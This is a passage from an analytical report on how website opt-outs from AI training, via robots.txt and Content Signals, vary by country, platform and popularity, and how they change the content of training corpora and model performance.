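| EU market, on the broad reading of the AI Act | All three countries' | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The last row assumes that the developer sells the model in the EU and treats every opt-out alike. Article 53 does not limit the duty to European authors, so the Japanese and American bloggers could benefit from it too. If refusal rates are equal, the shares stay the same.

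Only a law that applied according to the author's country would reduce the German share. The developer would get the same result by copying each blog in its author's country, or by choosing to obey opt-outs only on European sites. In each case, the share would fall by less than five percentage points, even with the invented rate of 20%.

Privacy law adds another difference between the countries. If each blogger names the neighbour who gave her the plums, and the developer sells a chatbot in all three countries, the German neighbour can object under the GDPR, the Japanese neighbour has a narrower right, and the Californian neighbour probably has none. Few neighbours are likely to object, however.

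### Knowing, using and obeying

The calculation assumes that authors know they can refuse and that they chose the opt-outs on their sites. But most of the American artists in the survey described earlier had never heard of robots.txt, and Lawenda found that vendor defaults produced between 15% and 78% of the opt-outs in five European countries' web domains. The law is unsettled on whether such a default counts as the rightholder's decision. If courts held that it did not, many European opt-outs could become invalid.

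A right to opt out also has little effect if few sites use it. In Lawenda's data, 0.70% of the German sites opt out. If the developer obeyed only German opt-outs and so left out 0.70% of the German recipe text, Germany's share would fall from 33.3% to 33.2%. This estimate assumes that all sites are the same size, which they are not.

The argument over ordinary language matters even less to the total. Counting opt-outs that appear only in terms of use would raise the share of German sites that opt out by about 5%, from 0.70% to roughly 0.74%. A win for Kneschke on this point could be decisive for an image agency with millions of pictures, but it would hardly change the number of German websites available for training.

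Authors without a legal right to refuse training can still do so with a robots.txt file, which works the same way in Ohio as in Munich. If a developer obeys it everywhere, the Japanese and American bloggers get the same result as the German one. Treating all sites alike is also simpler than working out where each author lives. The Swiss team behind the Apertus models applied robots.txt to its old crawls and did not limit this to European sites. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also intend to respect a common robots.txt signal against training, according to Cornelißen.

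It is hard for an individual author to check whether developers obey. The Advocate General points rightholders to the summaries of training data that the AI Act requires. But in its July 2025 template for these summaries, the European Commission asks large providers to list only the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content. A national newspaper may be listed, but a blog with forty recipes probably won't be, even if the developer used every page.

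## Which websites block AI crawlers, by country, platform and size

Because robots.txt files are public, researchers can count the websites that refuse AI crawlers. The file itself is simple. This example blocks OpenAI's training crawler:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

The first line names the crawler that the next rule applies to. The slash in the second line covers every address on the site, so GPTBot should fetch nothing. The asterisk stands for all crawlers without rules of their own, such as CCBot, and the last line gives the one folder they should stay out of. A publisher who wants to refuse several AI companies has to list each of their crawlers separately, as Quinn (2025) explains in a presentation for the news-industry body IPTC.

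In 2025 Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and speeds up their delivery, introduced an alternative called Content Signals. Website owners can add the line "Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no" to their robots.txt file to allow search engines to use the site but refuse AI training. The line doesn't prohibit crawling, so the refusal works only if AI developers check for it and leave the site's text out of their training data.

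### Do crawlers obey?

Obeying robots.txt is voluntary, but the best-known operators seem to do it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two sets of tests from 2025, one in the artists' study described earlier and one by Kim and colleagues, in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed robots.txt. Scrapers in general are probably less reliable, judging by the title of Kim and colleagues' paper, *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*.

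Text can also reach a developer through a crawler that the site forgot to block, or chose not to. OpenAI collects training text with GPTBot, but when someone asks ChatGPT about a web page, a different crawler, ChatGPT-User, fetches it. If the company trains on users' conversations, text from a site that blocked only GPTBot could end up in the training data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 10.6% of the million most visited websites blocked GPTBot and 6.5% blocked ChatGPT-User. Large publishers also treat training and search differently. Of the 70 examined in FT Strategies' *Robots.txt as strategic intent*, 39 fully blocked GPTBot, but only 16 blocked the crawler for OpenAI's search engine.

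Some newspapers with licensing agreements, including the Wall Street Journal, Bild and Le Monde, allow OpenAI's crawlers but block other companies'. Their articles can therefore be in one developer's corpus but not another's.

### Five countries under one directive

To compare countries under the same EU opt-out rule, Lawenda crawled all the German, Polish, Czech, Slovak and Hungarian domains that Common Crawl had recorded in recent months. In October 2026, 3,445,751 of these sites responded, and 45,837 (1.3%) opted out of AI training. Most did so with a robots.txt rule that barred a named AI crawler from the whole site, or with a Content Signal.

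Czech sites opted out at more than five times the rate of German sites. The table's last two columns show how much more likely a site in each country was to opt out than a German site, first overall and then after Lawenda adjusted for the site's platform.

| Country | Sites that opt out | Gap with Germany (percentage points) | Gap after allowing for platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | 3.82% | 3.24 | 0.33 |
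| Slovakia | 2.94% | 2.36 | 0.38 |
| Poland | 2.08% | 1.50 | 1.24 |
| Hungary | About 1.0% | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Germany | 0.70% | – | – |

The rates leave out 2,478 sites hosted by PixelX, a German company, so the gaps are slightly larger than the rates imply. Lawenda could recognise these sites only by the opt-out file that PixelX gives them, so he could not tell how many other PixelX customers had no opt-out.

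He traced each signal by comparing the site's robots.txt with the files that platforms and hosts write for their customers. He counted a file as a vendor default if it matched a template with a built-in opt-out, and as a vendor option if the customer had to switch the opt-out on. Some other files were identical on at least two sites, which suggests the owners used the same plugin or copied the same list. He classed all remaining files as individual. To check the method, he had a language model label 300 sites without access to his results. All but one of its labels matched his on whether the site opted out.

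A single template, from the online shop platform Shoptet, produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 70% of the Slovak ones. Shoptet writes the robots.txt file for the shops it hosts, and its default settings allow search but not AI training, so a shop opts out unless its owner changes them. Lawenda opened a trial shop and found the opt-out already selected. Among sites with Shoptet's template, 60% of the Czech ones and 62% of the Slovak ones opted out of AI training. About 1% had a line permitting all uses, and the rest had no Content Signal.

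Archived copies of 25 shops show that the line appeared on 23 of them between mid-August and mid-September 2026. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech rate would be 0.84%, so the rate probably more than quadrupled in a few weeks. Czech law had included the opt-out since January 2023.

Shoptet serves both the Czech and Slovak markets, which is why both countries differ so much from Germany. Without adjusting for platform, Lawenda found that a Czech site was 3.24 percentage points more likely to opt out than a German one. Comparing sites on the same platform reduced the gap to 0.33 points, so platforms accounted for about 90% of the original gap. They accounted for 84% of the gap between Slovakia and Germany. Both percentages are probably somewhat too high, because Lawenda identified platforms from the robots.txt file. If a shop had replaced its platform's file with its own, he counted it as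 having no platform.

Platforms explain little of the Polish gap. Most of it comes from how Lawenda built the Polish list, adding domains from nine earlier crawls and from links on other sites. On a list built like the other countries', only 1.32% of Polish sites opted out.

### Defaults and switches

An opt-out that a platform sets by default reaches far more sites than one that owners have to turn on themselves. IdoSell, a Polish shop platform, blocks AI crawlers unless the merchant decides otherwise, and 95.2% of its 2,558 Polish shops had the block. With Shoptet's shops included, the share on platforms with a default opt-out ranges from roughly 60% to 95%. Cloudflare offers a ready-made robots.txt that customers can switch on, but in each of the five countries, at most 2.1% of the sites it serves used it. Only 0.19% of sites on Squarespace, a website builder, had turned on its setting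 against AI crawlers.

Motivation makes a difference. In the artists' study, 17% of the artists on Squarespace had turned on the same setting, about 90 times the rate among Squarespace sites in Lawenda's data. The groups also differ in other ways, since the artists belonged to American professional associations, while the other sites are European and many are presumably small businesses. But even among artists, whose work AI companies had used to build image generators, five out of six had left the setting off. Part of the reason must be that most of the artists surveyed did not know that robots.txt existed.

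Opt-outs that owners write themselves are rare in all five countries. Individual files accounted for 42% of the opt-outs in Poland, 51% in Hungary and 58% in Germany, but software had apparently generated 43% of these files. When Lawenda ignored trivial differences between files, such as blank lines and the site's own name, fewer than one site in 200 in each country had an individual opt-out file.

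A platform that blocks AI crawlers by default can take thousands of sites out of training data, even though few of their owners made a decision about it. Platforms without such a default leave sites open to AI crawlers even when their owners would object.

### The sites that Common Crawl cannot list

Lawenda's country lists are taken from Common Crawl's archive. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so a site that blocks its crawler, CCBot, rarely appears in the archive. Researchers who measure blocking with these lists, or with any others taken from the archive, will miss many of the sites that block.

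Slovakia's domain registry publishes the names of all 493,505 .sk domains, which allowed Lawenda to measure the error in opt-out rates based on Common Crawl's list of sites. He drew 10,000 domains at random, and 7,787 responded. Of these, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% of sites on the Common Crawl list, so the list understates the country's opt-out rate by about a third. Sites that block CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, made up 2.75% of the sampled sites missing from the list and 0.35% of those on it. Other opt-outs were about equally common in both groups.

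Vendor defaults produced 71% of the opt-outs on the Slovak list but only 30% in the random sample, where individual files produced 47%. One reason is that Common Crawl records platform shops more regularly than other sites, so these shops make up a larger share of its list than of the Slovak web. If every vendor default in the sample disappeared, about 3.0% of the sites would still opt out. Platforms may therefore explain less of the gap between Slovakia and Germany than the 84% calculated from the lists. The German list could be even less representative than the Slovak one, since it covers only 13.4% of registered domains, against 23.7% in Slovakia. Nobody can check this, because the German registry does not publish its domains.

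Lists of sites taken from Common Crawl undercount opt-outs that block CCBot, because sites that block it never enter the archive. The lists therefore exaggerate the share of opt-outs that use Content Signals, which developers can easily overlook. A Slovak shop with Shoptet's default stays in Common Crawl, and a developer who doesn't look for Content Signals will train on its pages. Content Signals made up 81% of Czech opt-outs and 75% of Slovak ones, so the two countries with the highest opt-out rates may lose less text from training corpora than those rates suggest.

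Any count based on robots.txt also misses sites that block crawlers with a firewall or a service like Cloudflare, because those blocks don't appear in the file. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether they want to block AI crawlers.

### Popular sites and news

Popular sites opt out much more often than others. In the five countries Lawenda studied, sites on Tranco, a ranking of the most popular websites, opted out between 3.6 and 13 times as often as unranked sites. About 1% of each country's sites were ranked. The difference was greatest among the most popular sites. Of the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000, 31% opted out, compared with 0.70% of all German sites.

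Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the same pattern worldwide in 2025, using data from Google's Chrome browser. Of the thousand most visited sites, 25.2% blocked GPTBot, compared with 13.4% of the top 100,000 and 10.6% of the top million. Even the top million are relatively popular sites, which is one reason their rate is so far above Lawenda's rates.

Blocking also varies by subject. In the top million sites, 4.0% of shopping sites blocked GPTBot, compared with 9.0% of education sites and more than 14% of both entertainment sites and news and politics sites. News publishers sell text, and many fear that people who get the news from a chatbot will not visit their sites, while shops want customers to find their products by any route, including a chatbot.

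Among news outlets, those rated most accurate are the most likely to block AI crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied 3,668 outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for accuracy and political leaning. Of those rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% blocked GPTBot, compared with 8.4% of those rated mixed and 3.7% of those rated low. By political leaning, 58.0% of neutral outlets blocked it, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. These two differences partly overlap, since the outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check considers neutral are often those it considers accurate. However, the researchers found a similar political pattern when they instead classified sites by which registered American voters shared them on Twitter. Sites with audiences far to the left or right blocked AI crawlers less often than those with moderate audiences.

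Reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do, and the gap has grown. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found that the share of reputable sites blocking AI crawlers rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. Among misinformation sites the figure was 9.1%, and differences in popularity did not fully explain the gap. Careful publishers may object to AI training on principle, but they also tend to have lawyers, technical staff and subscriptions to protect, and robots.txt files do not show which of these reasons matters most.

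### News sites by country

In the best-known comparison of countries, the Reuters Institute checked the 15 most widely used online news sources in each of ten countries at the end of 2023. Overall, 48% blocked OpenAI's crawlers, ranging from 79% in the United States to 20% in Mexico and Poland. For Google's AI crawler, the range was from 60% in Germany to 7% in Poland and Spain. With only 15 sources per country, each website accounts for almost seven percentage points.

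Blocking rates may differ between countries partly because people use different kinds of outlets. Across the ten countries, 57% of newspaper and magazine sites blocked OpenAI, compared with 48% of broadcasters and 31% of outlets that began online. A country where people mostly read newspapers' websites would therefore tend to have a higher rate than one where they mostly read outlets that began online, even if each kind of outlet was equally likely to block in both countries.

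Later counts vary just as widely. *Extraction without compensation* (Davis, 2026) reports that 29.7% of 263 South African news sites blocked at least one AI crawler in December 2025, and 30.4% did in May 2026. In Brazil, only 7.2% of news sites did so in November 2025, according to CommBox's *The Protocol Gap*. About three-quarters of the news sites in each country had a robots.txt file, so most Brazilian publishers had the file but did not use it to block AI crawlers. Rates were much higher for large American news sites (81%) and large British ones (77%), according to Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*.

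These numbers are hard to compare because the South African count includes small outlets, while the American and British ones cover only leading sites. South Africa's largest publishers could be blocking AI crawlers as often as American ones do, even if almost none of its community papers block them. Davis reports a similar pattern, in which mainly large publishers are able to block crawlers, while small, community, independent and local-language outlets often remain open to them. If so, blocking slightly raises these smaller outlets' share of the South African news text in training corpora, where they otherwise have little text.

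IPTC's monthly survey, *Metawatch*, covers many more countries. In November 2026 it examined 477 publishers in 122 countries. It reports blocking only for publishers worldwide, so it cannot replace the Reuters Institute's older figures for each country. In its count of 504 publishers, 41.3% blocked CCBot, 38.1% blocked GPTBot and 29.9% blocked Google's AI training opt-out name. About half blocked none of the 63 AI crawlers that IPTC tracks, while a quarter blocked more than 20.

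IPTC does list the countries of publishers that use rarer signals. Of the 21 publishers that IPTC's *robots.txt* lists as using Content Signals, 14 are in Africa, Asia or Latin America, including outlets in Chad, Cambodia and Bolivia. One is the official news site of Afghanistan's Taliban government. All 21 refuse AI training, and 17 use the same combination of settings, which is also Shoptet's default. The identical settings suggest that some of these publishers used a ready-made file from a vendor such as Cloudflare. Such files could spread opt-outs to newsrooms that lack the staff to maintain their own list of crawlers.

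### Law, wealth, platform or type of site

The studies measure different things, but comparing their extremes gives a rough idea of what predicts blocking best.

| Comparison | Lower rate | Higher rate | Higher divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out that owners must switch on, or one set by default | At most 2.1% | At least 60% | At least 29 |
| All German sites, or German sites in the world's top 10,000 | 0.70% | 31.3% | 45 |
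| News outlets rated low for factual reporting, or high | 3.7% | 55.4% | 15 |
| All German sites, or all Czech sites | 0.70% | 3.82% | 5.5 |
| Top news sources in Poland, or in the United States | 20% | 79% | 4 |
| Shopping sites, or news and politics sites | 4.0% | More than 14% | At least 3.5 |

The best predictor of whether an ordinary website blocks AI crawlers is whether its platform opts out by default. Popularity has an equally large effect, but only about one site in a hundred is popular enough for it to matter. Among news sites, an outlet's reputation and type predict blocking better than its country does. The table shows substantial differences between countries, but most of the Czech one comes from the platform Shoptet, and the kinds of outlet people use may explain part of the American one.

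A country's law is a poor predictor of how often its websites block AI crawlers. American publishers have no legal right to opt out of training, yet their leading news sites block AI crawlers more than those of any other country in the Reuters Institute's comparison. Poland and Germany share the EU directive, but in 2023 three times as many top news sources blocked OpenAI in Germany as in Poland. Across all websites, however, Polish sites opt out more often than German ones. Lawenda could not separate the effect of the wording of each country's law from other differences between the countries, so the law may still have a small effect.

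European law has had a clearer influence on how publishers express an opt-out. The TDM Reservation Protocol, or TDMRep, is a format for the opt-outs that the EU directive allows. Four of the six publishers that IPTC lists as having the protocol's site-wide file (*/.well-known/tdmrep.json*) are French. Eight of the nine that it lists as putting the opt-out on individual pages (*TDMRep*) are in EU countries. Both groups are a tiny fraction of the roughly 500 publishers checked. The law may have a larger indirect effect if it encourages platforms to opt their customers out by default. A Czech company has more reason to do this than an American one, because its customers can claim a legal right. No one has shown that this is why Shoptet chose its default.

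National wealth doesn't explain the differences well either. The Reuters Institute found more blocking in richer countries overall, but Poland had the same rate as Mexico. South African news sites block AI crawlers about four times as often as Brazilian ones, although Brazil has the higher income per person. Germany is the richest of Lawenda's five countries and has the lowest rate. Money seems to matter more within a country, where large publishers can pay for the expertise to block crawlers and can better withstand losing visitors from AI services. But owners of small sites may also have good reasons not to block, such as wanting chatbots to recommend them.

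These rates count websites rather than amounts of text, and the sites with the most text restrict crawlers more often than others. Longpre and colleagues found restrictive robots.txt rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains with the most text in three training corpora, compared with 3.4% of a random sample of domains in the same corpora. A country with a low opt-out rate could therefore still lose much of its text from training data if the few sites that opt out belong to its largest publishers.

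## What is left in the corpus when opt-outs are obeyed

The effect of blocking on a model depends on how much text its developer then leaves out. Many sites began to block AI crawlers only after years of open publishing, so that amount depends largely on whether developers keep the copies they already have.

### Old copies and new refusals

Suppose a newspaper has published 10,000 articles a year since the start of 2014 and has blocked all AI crawlers since January 2024. By the end of 2025 it has published 120,000 articles. If a developer obeys robots.txt only at the time of crawling, it keeps the 100,000 articles it collected before the block and misses the other 20,000, a sixth of the total. If it also applies the current robots.txt to its old crawls, it loses all 120,000.

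The first developer's model will be trained on the newspaper's reporting from 2015 but not from 2025, and the gap grows each year. Even a company founded in 2025 can get the older articles from Common Crawl's archive.

*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of 8 trillion tokens in 193 languages, built from web crawls mostly from 2012 to 2022 and filtered with the robots.txt files saved in those crawls. The filter removes pages that robots.txt disallowed when they were crawled, but keeps pages whose owners opted out later. OpenAI announced in August 2023 that its crawler would obey robots.txt, so most refusals aimed at AI came too late for this filter.

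Developers who rely on Common Crawl to obey opt-outs for them also miss many current ones. Among the sites in Lawenda's five country lists that bar AI crawlers by name, the share that also bars Common Crawl's CCBot ranges from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland. Common Crawl can still collect the rest, so developers have to check for bans on other AI crawlers themselves.

Unlike text archives, which keep copies of deleted blog posts, image datasets often contain only links to the pictures. CommonPool, for example, links to 12.8 billion captioned pictures found through Common Crawl, and each user has to download them again. A photographer who takes a picture offline therefore keeps it from later users of the dataset. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) found that 9.8 million of the 12.8 million links in CommonPool's smallest version still worked.

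### From 1% of the text to 8%

*Consent in Crisis*, published in July 2024, was the first large audit of how much training text comes from sites that opt out. Longpre and colleagues examined 14,000 web domains behind three large corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, using monthly copies of the domains' robots.txt files going back to 2016. They counted a site's text as restricted if the file barred at least one of several AI developers or web archives from the whole site.

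About 1% of the tokens were restricted in mid-2023, and 5–7% were restricted by April 2024. On the domains with the most text, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. Among these domains, news sites changed most, from 3% of tokens restricted to nearly 45%. Longpre and colleagues predicted that another 2–4% of all tokens would become restricted by April 2025, and that corpora which respected the restrictions would contain less news and fewer forum posts, and their text would be older.

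Later audits used other corpora and other rules. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly checking the forecast. It found that applying the robots.txt files of January 2025 removed 8% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, the part of the English corpus FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational.

| Audit | Date of the robots.txt files | Text examined | Tokens from sites or pages that refuse |
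|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Mid-2023 | C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma | About 1% |
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma | 5–7% |
| Fan and colleagues | January 2025 | FineWeb-Edu | 8% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | August 2025 | FineWeb-Edu pages from popular sites, collected before 2024 | More than 20% |

The jump in the last row does not mean that refusals more than doubled in seven months. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled only pages from the million most visited websites, which block crawlers more often than others, and they checked the rules for each page as well as for whole sites. But they counted only blocks on Common Crawl's crawlers, so their figure is lower than it would be if they had counted blocks on all AI crawlers.

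Developers would lose far more if they also obeyed terms of service. Longpre and colleagues found that terms restricting crawling covered 45% of C4's tokens. Lee and colleagues found something similar for pictures in the English part of CommonPool's smallest version. The 50 largest sources supplied about 45% of the pictures that could still be downloaded, and 60% of the pictures from those sources came from sites whose terms prohibited scraping.

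### English and other languages

Unusually, the Swiss team behind the Apertus models applied new opt-outs to old text and published the result by language. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team ranked websites by how much text each supplied, then checked the robots.txt files of the top million English sites and the top million in other languages. They treated a site as refusing if its file barred all crawlers or any one of eleven named AI crawlers. If they could not get the file, they kept the text, so websites that had closed down stayed in the corpus.

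They report the effect on two pools of text, FineWeb-Edu for English and FineWeb2 for more than 1,800 other languages.

| Pool | Before (trillion tokens) | After (trillion tokens) | Withheld | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | 4.5 | 8.2% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Multilingual | 47 | 45 | 4.3% | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| Both | 51.9 | 49.5 | 4.6% | 100% | 100% |

Opt-outs removed 8.2% of the English text and 4.6% of the two pools combined, so by the share formula English kept about 96% of its former share. If the multilingual pool had lost no text, the English share would have fallen slightly further, to 8.7%.

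Even this small change is uncertain, because the published totals are rounded. The multilingual pool could have lost 2% to 6% of its tokens and the English pool 6% to 10%. If both had lost 6%, their shares would not have changed. The team's own estimates of the losses, about 8% for English and 4% for the other languages, make that unlikely.

The English pool also contained only pages that a classifier had rated educational, while the multilingual pool had no such filter. If educational pages come from sites that block more often than average, the 8% overstates the refusal rate for English text as a whole. The filter also explains why English makes up only 9% of the two pools but about 41% of Common Crawl's pages.

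The model was trained on a different mix of languages from either pool. In the first stage of training, the team combined 4.8 trillion tokens of English web text with 3.6 trillion in other languages, so English made up about 58% of the web text. The team's choice of proportions raised the English share by almost 50 percentage points, after opt-outs had lowered it by 0.3.

Within the multilingual pool, the losses fell mainly on European languages with a lot of text. The report does not give figures for each language, but suppose, as an invented example, that those languages made up half of the pool and accounted for the whole loss of 2 trillion tokens. Their refusal rate would be 8.5%, about the same as that of English, while the other languages in the pool would lose nothing. The European languages' share of the pool would fall from 50% to 47.8%. Obeying opt-outs would then move the corpus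 slightly closer to the mix of languages the world's population speaks, because languages such as German and Polish have far more pages than their numbers of speakers would suggest.

Part of this pattern may come from the method. The team chose the million non-English sites by volume of text, and those sites had to cover more than 1,800 languages. A newspaper in a small language may have published too little text to make the list. If so, its text stayed in the corpus regardless of its robots.txt file.

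What is left also depends on which crawler names a developer looks for. Hernández-Cano and colleagues counted about 2.2 million English documents from sites that barred at least one crawler on their list. Rules against OpenAI's GPTBot covered 82% of these documents, rules against CCBot 64% and rules against Meta's crawler 18%. Rules against PanguBot, from the Chinese company Huawei, covered 2.4%. If each company obeyed only the rules for its own crawler, OpenAI would lose more than four times as many of these documents as Meta.

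The same filter would miss many of today's opt-outs because it checks for crawler names, not Content Signals. A developer who applied Content Signals to old crawls would delete years of text from thousands of Czech shops because Shoptet recently made opting out the default.

### What a model loses

Fan and colleagues sorted FineWeb-Edu by topic and format before and after removing the sites that had opted out. The 20 sites that lost the most documents were mainly about news, science and technology, or health. The shares of news articles and of science and technology fell, and the share of personal blogs rose, but otherwise the mix barely changed. Since blogs tend to have individual authors and news sites have staff, obeying opt-outs seems to have slightly increased the share of this corpus written by individuals.

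Researchers defined the *data compliance gap* to find out whether the missing text matters. It is the difference in test results between two otherwise identical models, one trained on all the text and the other only on text from sites that had not opted out. They measured it using models with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, each trained on 100 billion tokens.

The model trained on everything and the one trained without opted-out data scored about the same on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, averaging 42.5% and 42.8%. The second model's lead comes entirely from one test, about what pronouns refer to, on which it scored 5.3 points higher. Without that test, it trails 41.1% to 41.4%.

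The researchers then removed 1,158 news publishers from the compliant corpus, whether or not they had opted out. This cut another 4% of the tokens. The model's average score was 42.6%, and it did no worse on questions about recent changes to Wikipedia articles or about political claims.

More specialised tests did show losses. The model trained without opted-out text was worse at recalling facts from tables and lists, and at answering questions designed to mislead it. It also did slightly worse on questions about what particular publishers had reported. Of 1,000 questions drawn from New York Times articles, it answered 27.5% correctly, against 28.9% for the model trained on the full corpus.

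The medical result comes from a version of the experiment that used less compute. The team took a model that had already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of compliant text and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without text from one group of sites that had opted out. Adding back the medical sites raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%. Adding back news, or mathematics and science, changed that score by only 0.2 points, which suggests that the medical gain was more than noise. The medical sites also raised the score on a test of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. In a much shorter run of 100 billion tokens in total, adding them did not improve the biomedical score and raised the health and science score by only 0.6 points, so the evidence for a medical gap comes mostly from the longer run.

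These experiments support the view that a developer can respect opt-outs and still train a generally capable model. They provide much less evidence about whose knowledge and views the model loses, since none of them compared countries or included questions about values. The corpus was also in English, and the political questions came from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. American politics probably has more surviving coverage elsewhere on the web than any other subject, so removing news about Slovak or Kenyan politics could do more damage.

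The gap may also change with scale. A model with 1.5 billion parameters is tiny by current standards, and a larger one can retain more of the detail that only a specialist publisher provides. Both models in the main comparison trained on 100 billion tokens, a small part of either corpus, so the comparison tested the change in the mix of text but not the effect of having 8% less of it. That shortage would matter to a developer that had already used all the good text it could find, particularly in a language with little text available.

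### Reliability and political leaning

FineWeb takes its text from Common Crawl, so opt-outs are applied only when pages are crawled. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the FineWeb text collected in 2020 with that from 2025, after many reliable and politically moderate sites had started to block crawlers. The share of tokens from news outlets rated high for factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. The share from sites they call hyperpartisan, whose links were shared on Twitter mostly by registered Democrats or mostly by registered Republicans, rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. The hyperpartisan figures presumably cover only text from sites with a political score.

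"Hyperpartisan" here describes a site's audience, not necessarily its content. Word pairs typical of left-leaning sites include "student" with "Yale" and "grants" with "NIH", the American medical research agency. On right-leaning sites, "Jesus" and "God" often appear together. The category therefore seems to include universities and churches as well as political campaigners.

Blocking could explain most of the rise in the hyperpartisan share, though Bouchaud and Ramaciotti expressly do not claim that it caused the rise. In 2025, 18.5% of the sites with balanced audiences blocked GPTBot, against about 7% of hyperpartisan sites. If each group had withheld that percentage of its text, the hyperpartisan share would have grown from 27.7% to 30.4% by the share formula, compared with the observed 31.0%.

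The same reasoning works for reliable news. Of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% block GPTBot. If these highly rated outlets as a group withheld the same percentage of their text, and the whole corpus lost 8%, their share of the corpus would fall from 0.46% to 0.22%, slightly more than it actually fell.

The timing also fits. In September 2022, before many sites began blocking AI crawlers, balanced and hyperpartisan sites blocked CCBot at similar rates, 2.6% and 3.0%.

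The calculation is only a plausibility check. It applies blocking rates for websites to text, and it uses the rates for GPTBot although CCBot is the crawler that supplies FineWeb. Common Crawl's choice of pages also changes from year to year, and sites may have published more or less than before. A better test would follow the same outlets over time and compare those that blocked CCBot with similar ones that didn't. If only the first group's text in the corpus shrank, blocking would be the likely cause.

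The size of the change is also uncertain. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compare the years before and after 2023 and report that left-leaning hyperpartisan sites gained 54.6% and right-leaning ones 43.5%, while balanced sites lost 11.3%. These increases are several times the 12% rise between 2020 and 2025, and the paper does not explain the difference.

The share of FineWeb's text that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards, although the text became worse in other respects. A corpus can therefore lose reliable journalism while gaining tutorials and explanations, and a single quality score would show this as an improvement.

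### Republished copies

Text from a site that opts out often survives on other sites. Fan and colleagues searched FineWeb-Edu for documents that shared a run of 50 tokens with a New York Times page. These documents made up 0.354% of the full corpus and 0.267% of the version filtered to respect opt-outs. The researchers read some of the remaining matches and found that many were republished articles.

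The search does not show that three-quarters of the newspaper's text remained. A run of 50 tokens is only a few sentences, so a page that quotes one long passage counts as a match. A popular article may also have many copies while most articles have none. The search misses paraphrases, from which a model can learn the same facts without seeing the newspaper's words.

For Medical Xpress, a health news site, the proportion of matching documents fell only from 0.702% to 0.637%. The matches that the researchers examined were texts that Medical Xpress had republished from elsewhere, so its opt-out removed only its own copy. Forum answers are less likely than press releases to appear on more than one site, and the proportion for Stack Exchange fell further, from 0.539% to 0.348%. The remaining Stack Exchange matches were mostly references to other websites.

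Republication therefore favours writers whose work others copy. A report from a large English-language newspaper may appear on dozens of sites in several countries, and some of those sites will allow crawlers. Fewer sites could republish a Slovak local paper's articles, so its opt-out probably removes more of its reporting. Fan and colleagues measured only English text, but counting surviving copies in other languages would show whether opt-outs remove more there.

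### Licensing deals

A licence can bring back text that a publisher withholds from everyone else. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti name six newspapers that make such an exception for OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, the Washington Post and The Times of London are in English, Bild is in German, and Le Monde is in French. All six are large publications in languages that already have plenty of text online.

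Deals of this kind can create a skew between languages even where refusals did not. Suppose a developer has equal amounts of text in two languages, and publishers in each withhold 10% of it. Each language still makes up 50% of the remaining text. If the developer then buys access to half of the withheld text in one language, that language has 95 tokens for every 90 in the other, and its share rises to 51.4%.

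An open project such as Apertus, which drops any site that bars even one crawler on the list, still leaves out all six newspapers as long as they bar one of OpenAI's rivals. OpenAI's models can learn from recent issues of Le Monde, while Apertus, a Swiss model built partly to serve French speakers, has to learn about France from sites that were not paid and did not opt out.

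## Whether the origin of training text changes a model's values and knowledge

A model trained on recent issues of Le Monde may contain information about French politics that another model lacks. It may also give a different answer when someone asks whether France should admit more immigrants. Knowledge and opinions need separate evidence, because a model can correctly predict what most French people think and still give a different view when asked for its own. Even if text from a country strongly influences a model, opt-outs that withhold a few per cent of that text may not noticeably change its answers.

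### Comparing a model's answers with a country's

Researchers usually measure a model's values by giving it opinion survey questions and comparing its answers with those of people in different countries. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions for this purpose. Of these, 353 come from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and values, and the rest come from Pew Research Center surveys. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, recorded the probability that one of its models gave to each answer and compared it with the percentage of people in each country who chose that answer.

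One survey question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model's probability of choosing "a strong economy" was 1.35%. Among survey respondents, 41.2% of Americans, 48.7% of Turks and 83.1% of Russians chose it.

To express such gaps as one number, the team used the Jensen-Shannon distance. Let *P* be the model's probabilities, *Q* the country's percentages and *M* the average of the two. Then

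distance = √( ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*) )

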